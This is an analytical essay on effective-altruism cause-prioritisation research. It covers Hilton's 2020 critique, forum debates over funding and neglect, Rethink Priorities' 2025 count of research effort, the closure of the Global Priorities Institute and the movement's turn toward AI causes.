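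The best choice is to spend £3.75m on safety and the rest on growth, which produces about 105.6. Spending everything on growth produces 100 and spending everything on safety produces 90, so a ranked list would put growth first. The split does better because growth makes survival more valuable and is itself worth more when survival is more likely. A researcher could reach the same split by ranking the two causes again after every pound, but would need the model to do so.

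Trammell admitted that the answers depend on how the modeller builds the model. A forum user, jackmalde, added that key results in GPI's research were highly sensitive to a few parameters. In the invented model, the donor should spend £5m on safety if each £1m adds 5 points instead of 4, and nothing if it adds 2.5 points or fewer. The choice between causes then depends on one number, which somebody still has to estimate.

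jackmalde's example was a paper by Christian Tarsney, in which the case for longtermism depends largely on how often later events wipe out the effects of earlier attempts to change humanity's course. He asked whether anyone was estimating such parameters. Trammell agreed that the theoretical work would benefit from this, but did not expect GPI's two new economists to take it up soon. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, had calculated with a simple model that a better estimate of the discount rate, which governs how fast philanthropists should spend, could matter more than any particular cause.

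Trammell's objection means that Hilton's survey probably missed some research, though the two papers he named were still being polished before going on GPI's website. Trammell's exchange with jackmalde supports Hilton's case more than it weakens it, because two people who knew the work had identified a useful question and neither could name anyone working on it. The question may also be very hard, but nobody had yet tried and failed to answer it.

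### Who would pay for a new organisation

Hilton wanted new organisations to fill the gap. Michael Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, explained why funders might not support them. Funders often want to see that existing organisations approve of a newcomer, so these organisations act as gatekeepers. But they have already decided not to prioritise the novel research, or they would be doing it themselves. The more novel a project is, the less approval it will have and the less likely it is to start. Plant's only suggestion was that funders who want new research must be prepared to back it on their own judgment.

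Hutchinson thought this might put people off unduly. She had won support for GPI even though its work was unusually theoretical and its route to practical results less direct. Getting money from Open Philanthropy took a long time, but she found the process useful because the funder asked for a clear plan with milestones for checking whether the institute was on track. She advised founders to consult people early, send them short documents, put specific questions to the people best placed to answer them, and seek out sceptics.

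She acknowledged that already working at CEA made things easier. Her experience shows that an insider with a good plan could get past the gatekeepers, but not how often others failed, since founders whose projects never started are less likely to comment. Wiebe had found the same bias in the argument from past research. A reader called omernevo, who was planning a project on careers, had also found existing organisations open and very helpful. Such help is valuable, but it costs the organisations much less than a grant would.

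Ozzie Gooen, who was working on forecasting tools, said that small, continuing projects were often too small for Open Philanthropy and too big for EA Funds, which distributes donors' money and relied mostly on volunteers. Some donors also feared that a group doing this research badly could do more harm than good, he said, so they trusted few people to lead it. Funders have much less control over a new group than employers have over new staff, and hardly anyone had time to check each group carefully. Established researchers had spent years building expertise in AI or animal welfare and would lose much of its value by switching fields.

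Hilton doubted that the fear of harm was justified, except in a few very specific cases, because people would probably just ignore poor research. But his own theory of change requires a new group to persuade people with money to act on its findings, and a group that can move £100m to a better use can also move it to a worse one. His argument about staff was stronger. He believed Rethink Priorities had been surprised by how many strong applicants it had for research posts. Gooen answered that junior researchers lacked chances to gain experience and a reputation, and that probably only a few of them could pioneer a new field.

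Research funded by academia can still serve different aims. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan wrote that GPI's staff had debated several theories of change. They could build academic credibility to gain long-term influence, produce research that philanthropists and policymakers could use sooner, address policymakers and the public directly, or influence the next generation through university teaching. GPI had concentrated on credibility, and had made much more progress in philosophy than in economics. He doubted that one institute could pursue all four aims effectively, and hoped that other groups would pursue some of them.

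### Evidence that could separate neglect from difficulty

A small amount of published research could mean either that people put in little effort or that their effort produced little. When Tobias Baumann pointed Hilton to three recent advances in prioritisation, another reader remarked that so short a list suggested that relatively little such research had taken place or that little of it had been useful.

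Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many people were doing the research. The discussion gives only partial figures, such as the 10% of staff time at 80,000 Hours and Dickens's estimate that about half a dozen people were working on the problems in GPI's agenda. Low output from six people would be very weak evidence about what sixty could do. Snodin's longer list of organisations implies a much larger effort, but he did not estimate how much of each organisation's time went to this research.

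The histories of individual projects would be more informative. Neglect would be the likelier explanation if funders had turned away capable teams with worked-out plans, and difficulty if teams with money and freedom kept setting comparisons aside to study something more basic, as AI Impacts did. GiveWell's failure to widen its research fits both explanations, since it had the plans but too few staff who could carry them out. Hilton suggested interviewing people who had tried, and drafting a research agenda to see whether it contained any easy questions. A funder could go further and pay several teams to compare the same few causes, then see whether they finished and whether their answers agreed.

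The research can be both hard and neglected, so a donor would still have to consider the two explanations together. In the £1m example, lowering the chance of success from 5% to 2% cuts the expected gain from £5m to £2m, and the project is still worth funding. If the chance stays at 5% but funders would move only half the money, the expected gain is £2.5m. With both changes it is £1m, the same as the cost of the research.

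## What was done between late 2020 and 2026

### Hilton's own work

Hilton never got funding for the policy research he had in mind. In his 2025 retrospective, he recalled trying to raise money to expand the parliamentary group's staff, mostly so that they could do more policy research, and having failed by January 2021. In February he received another job offer and cut his work for the group to one day a week.

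Hilton became co-director, with Caroline Baylon, of the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank that provided the secretariat for the APPG for Future Generations, according to the group's *About the Secretariat*. The centre focused on global catastrophic risks and long-term thinking in government, so it had already chosen its subject, whereas Hilton had wanted somebody to compare subjects such as macroeconomics and nuclear non-proliferation.

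Hilton came to suspect that funders were holding policy work back. In August 2022, he wrote in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (weeatquince, 2022) that the fund had publicly reported only one grant for influencing policy, which went to his own group. He knew of five other applicants the fund had rejected, though they had looked competent to him. Staff had also told him that they set a higher bar for policy work than for other work.

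Habryka, one of the fund's managers, replied that he was probably the most sceptical of them about policy and knew of hardly any policy successes for the long-term future. He added that Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date had gone to CSET, a policy research centre, and that nearly all policy applicants ask the fund not to publish a write-up. The public record therefore understates how much policy work gets funded. Grace had warned in 2014 that donors might have considered prioritisation research and rejected it. Habryka's reply suggests that something similar had happened with policy advocacy, at least at this fund.

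By March 2022 Hilton was posting research reports for the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship. A CSER profile lists him as the incubator's director of research. He still held that post in April 2024, when he introduced its guide for founders of policy charities. By then the organisation had renamed itself Ambitious Impact (AIM). The guide explains what policy jobs are like, how to bring about change and how to measure it. In *AIM's new guide to launching a high-impact non-profit policy organization*, Hilton wrote that his years in Parliament had convinced him that "policy change is really just not that hard". In his account, you work out what could change, tell officials what they would need to do and network until they hear you, and sometimes they listen. But AIM's trainees were not keen, because feedback is slow and results are hard to measure.

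Hilton's retrospective in December 2025 was more cautious. The UK government had promised in March 2021 to review how it assesses risks, and he found noticeable improvements. Officials now looked at some risks over five years instead of two. But the public risk register still left out AI risk and very unlikely disasters such as super-volcanoes, and he lowered his rating of the group's UK achievements from high to medium. He lowered his rating of the other main success, a Scottish plan for a Future Generations Commissioner, from medium to low because the Scottish government had still not created the post. He also cut the group's share of the credit for the plan from 95% to 45%, because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021.

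Hilton now leaned more towards asking for specific policies than improving government in general, and thought more work on particular risks might have achieved more. He also recommended that policy groups check their results after five and ten years. If groups working on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons all did this, researchers would have some evidence for the comparison he had asked for in 2020. However, the ratings measure progress towards each group's own goals, not the value of those goals.

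### The search for new causes

In December 2020, NunoSempere published *Big List of Cause Candidates*, which collected dozens of scattered forum posts proposing new causes or interventions, sorted them into categories and briefly summarised some. Another user later extended the list to March 2022. As a first step towards ranking the candidates, Sempere and Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the project, considered asking forecasters to predict which would still look promising after much more rigorous research, but they did not do this. The list made candidates easier to find but came with no funding.

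In January 2021, Charity Entrepreneurship proposed a charity to explore new causes, and the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) later did this kind of work. This was closer to what Hilton wanted than a list was, because it paid staff to look for new causes. In 2026, a forum user who wanted far more of this work described CEARCH as a tiny team doing desk research.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy offered outsiders $120,000 in prizes for essays that suggested a new area for it to fund or answered questions it had set. Smith, in *Cause Exploration Prizes*, reported more than 150 good-faith entries. The top prize of $25,000 went to an essay on pesticides and other chemicals that harm the nervous system. Essays on violence against women and girls, sickle cell disease and shareholder activism won $15,000 each. Twenty others won $500 each, and Open Philanthropy planned to offer $200 to everyone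 who had entered in good faith. With 150 entrants, the prizes and payments would total about $110,000.

The judges compared essays, and an essay could win by explaining one problem well. They had not checked every claim, and a prize did not commit Open Philanthropy to funding the cause. Only the prize money was certainly paid out. Smith called the process a trial and did not know whether it would happen again. Still, the response is evidence against the idea that few people would do such work, since more than 150 entries came in even though the prize for most entrants was $200.

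### Comparing interventions from different causes

In 2025 a team at Rethink Priorities distinguished three kinds of prioritisation: cause-level ranking, which compares whole causes; within-cause prioritisation, which compares interventions inside one cause; and cross-cause prioritisation, which compares specific interventions regardless of cause. An invented example shows why the choice between them matters. Its figures are units of good per £1,000.

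| | Weakest intervention | Middle | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Cause B | 1 | 2 | 60 | 21 |

A researcher who ranks the causes by their averages picks A, and a specialist in A then finds the intervention worth 40. Neither has made a mistake, but someone comparing interventions across both causes would have found the one worth 60. The team at Rethink Priorities listed as an open question whether ranking causes means estimating the average intervention in each cause or the best ones. A researcher who estimated the best ones would pick B, which contains the intervention worth 60.

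One difficulty in comparing causes is that their benefits come in different units. Suppose that for £1,000 one campaign prevents 200 years of suffering in chickens, another prevents 100, and a health programme prevents 20 years of suffering in people. Let *w* be how much a year of a chicken's suffering counts compared with a year of a person's. The first campaign is worth 200*w* and the second 100*w*, so the first is twice as good whatever *w* is. But it beats the health programme only if *w* is above 0.1. One critic of the 2025 work used an illustrative range for *w* of 0.01 to 0.9. With that range, the first campaign is worth between 2 and 180 years of human suffering prevented, compared with the health programme's 20.

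The critic concluded that cross-cause work becomes much less attractive to anyone who dislikes uncertainty. One of the researchers replied that a donor who declines to make the comparison is still just as uncertain about it. That is right, but it does not mean that more research would help. If philosophers and biologists cannot narrow the range for *w*, a better model will only show more precisely how much the answer depends on *w*.

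Rethink Priorities had built such a model, the Cross-Cause Model, which starts from individual interventions. The same researcher called it a rare example of the work needed to rank interventions across causes. His team admitted that it had been hard to fit all the relevant considerations and their uncertainty into a single model.

### Rethink Priorities' count of 2025

The team then estimated how much of each kind of work the movement was doing by counting full-time equivalents (FTE) at ten organisations. One FTE is the work of one full-time person.

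| Organisation | Within-cause | Cause-level | Cross-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Open Philanthropy | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ambitious Impact | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
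| EA Funds | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Published total | 198.1 | 19.5 | 3.95 |
| Share | 89.4% | 8.8% | 1.8% |

(The published totals seem to put Longview's 0.05 in the wrong column, which makes no difference to the shares.)

The team counted 39 researchers on GiveWell's website, excluding research operations, and classed them all as doing within-cause work because GiveWell specialises in global health. For GovAI, which studies the governance of AI, the team counted 22 staff outside operations, 20 affiliates at 15% of their time, and 30 fellows who each stayed three months, which it treated as about seven full-time equivalents.

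Some of these choices are generous. Of Open Philanthropy's 59 within-cause FTE, about 45 mainly made grants and only 14 were on research teams. Grantmakers choose between projects, which is not what Hilton meant by research. Excluding those 45 lowers the within-cause share to 86.7%, so the broad result still holds.

The cause-level figure is more doubtful. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) supplied 15.8 of the 19.5 FTE, but the team wrote that GPI generally did not compare causes or named interventions. It worked on foundational questions that matter to all three kinds of prioritisation. The other nine organisations had 3.7 FTE between them for ranking causes. Hilton complained in 2020 that hardly anyone compared causes with one another, and on this evidence that was still true five years later.

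A reader objected that the shares depend on how finely one divides the causes. The team had used three: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. If farmed and wild animals were separate causes, a study comparing them would count as cause-level prioritisation instead of within-cause. If there were only one cause, all prioritisation would be within-cause.

One of the researchers, David Moss, answered that someone choosing between meat substitutes and corporate campaigns is still not comparing either with nuclear security. Relabelling the work would not produce that comparison. He added that studying narrower causes is more like studying interventions, with more data and less abstract argument.

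The reader was not fully convinced. People who argue over whether to help present or future generations seem to be ranking causes, though both fall under human welfare. Partial rankings can also be combined. If one study ranks farmed animals above present people, and another ranks wild animals above farmed ones, then wild animals rank above present people, though nobody has compared them directly. Moss accepted a tension in the definitions but doubted that partial rankings could often be combined. Many studies within a cause don't estimate cost-effectiveness, and those that do may use different units or standards of evidence.

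The reader concluded that the results were probably robust, but wanted the exercise repeated with about 15 causes. The size of the imbalance supports his view that they are robust. A finer division would have to reclassify about 87 of the 198.1 FTE to bring the within-cause share down to half. That would require many people to be comparing broad areas within global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risk, and the team's descriptions of the organisations give little sign of this.

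Another reader, Richard, pointed out that GiveWell's founders had begun by comparing causes. They found that education and other standard charitable causes looked unpromising and quickly settled on global poverty, so the specialists who followed were building on that comparison. The researchers agreed, but said that more and more people now worked for projects whose money could only go to one cause. Hilton had described the same pattern in 2020.

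The team wrote that the movement "may well be radically misallocating its prioritization efforts". The count alone cannot show this. A donor may need to rank causes only occasionally but has to choose between charities every year, so a sensible split of research effort could be very uneven. The team said it was not trying to find the right balance, and proposed measuring how much each kind of research improves decisions. It also had a stake in the answer, because its own members did 3 of the 3.95 FTE of cross-cause work.

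### The closure of GPI

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Without it, the count looks like this:

| | Within-cause | Cause-level | Cross-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 198.1 (89.4%) | 19.5 (8.8%) | 3.95 (1.8%) |
| Without GPI | 193.9 (96.5%) | 3.7 (1.8%) | 3.35 (1.7%) |

About seven FTE remain outside within-cause work, and 5.2 of them were at Rethink Priorities. The recalculation assumes that GPI's researchers stopped doing this work and nobody replaced them. GPI expected a community of researchers to continue working on many of its questions, so the true loss may be smaller.

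By the time GPI closed, it had done more of what Hilton wanted than he had expected. Its papers were no longer all philosophy. Its final list of publications has a long economics section, which includes work on estimating long-term effects without long-term data, how policymakers respond to evidence, and whether reducing extinction risk is uniquely cost-effective. The list also includes, as a 2024 working paper, the paper on existential risk and growth that Trammell had mentioned in a comment on Hilton's post. These papers bear on the long-run effects, policy influence and comparisons that Hilton had found missing, but together they do not provide a ranking of causes.

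### The turn to AI

In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it was going "all-in on AI", as Rethink Priorities' team put it. Before the announcement, the team would have credited 80,000 Hours with about three FTE of cause-level ranking, one of cross-cause work and one of within-cause work. Afterwards, it counted all five as within-cause. Under the earlier split, the ten organisations would have had 27.45 FTE on cause-level and cross-cause work combined. 80,000 Hours' turn to AI and the closure of GPI together reduced that to 7.05, a fall of about three quarters.

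Whether the narrowing was a mistake depends on how strong the case for prioritising AI is. Rethink Priorities' team accepted that specialising makes sense for people who are very confident that one area faces extraordinary risks, but also argued that fast technological change is a reason to re-examine which causes are urgent. Rapid progress in AI may make it the obvious priority, or may change the prospects of global health and animal welfare so much that old comparisons no longer hold.

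Neither possibility answers Hilton's doubt about AI policy. A careers advice organisation that decides to concentrate on AI has judged the cause as a whole. To answer him, it would have to show that AI is also the best use of political access. That may well be true, and Hilton did not oppose AI policy. In December 2022 he posted a list of concrete AI policies he had written in 2019.

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, proposed in 2025 that it recognise seven causes connected with AI. These were AI safety, the character of AI systems, their welfare, their economic and political rights, AI-driven persuasion, the use of AI to improve reasoning and coordination, and the risk that people use AI to stage a coup. Several of these are mainly political problems, so a former civil servant could work on preventing coups or on rights for AI systems without being able to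 program. The list therefore gives policy people a clearer reason to consider AI than the alignment argument did.

MacAskill's list is some evidence against Hilton's fear that the movement would never recognise a fourth cause, because it includes the welfare of AI systems, which is a different problem from human extinction. But the reader who questioned Rethink Priorities' categories used the same list as his example. Ranking its seven items compares causes only if each item counts as a separate cause, rather than as part of a single cause, AI. Either way, a policy adviser could not use the ranking to choose between work on AI coups and work on nuclear non-proliferation.

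### The position in 2026

In 2026 the same forum user who called CEARCH tiny argued that the movement had no proper way of discovering new causes. Looking for them is hard to explain, hard to fund and risky for a career, unlike work within established causes. EA Funds had four funds and no category for other causes. Someone who posted a new cause on the forum would probably get modest attention for a day or two from people with no money to allocate. The user also said that even the 9% in Rethink Priorities' count was mostly ranking known causes. Given what GPI did, most of that 9% probably did not involve ranking causes at all, but the shortage of discovery is just as severe.

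A member of the forum's staff disagreed that the system was failing so badly, and thought that a post about eradicating screwworm, a parasitic fly, had helped launch a project that was now seeking funding. EA Funds had paid Alfredo Parra for six months to work partly on prioritisation research into extreme pain, and he had since founded an organisation called ClusterFree. The staff member also suggested that local groups could look for new causes at almost no cost. The critic replied that nobody proposes leaving within-cause research to volunteers.

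The examples show that ideas from outside the main causes could still attract money, and more easily than Hilton's account of funders suggested. They do not show how often this happened, and the critic said a few successes were compatible with discovery receiving a tiny share of the total.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reported in *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* that AIM had helped to launch 50 nonprofits, working on problems from lead poisoning to farm animal welfare. Recruiting founders gives AIM a practical way to act on its research, which Hilton had said a new research group would lack. But AIM covers many causes and does little to rank them. In the 2025 count, its researchers spent about 4 FTE comparing interventions within causes and at most 0.2 FTE comparing causes.
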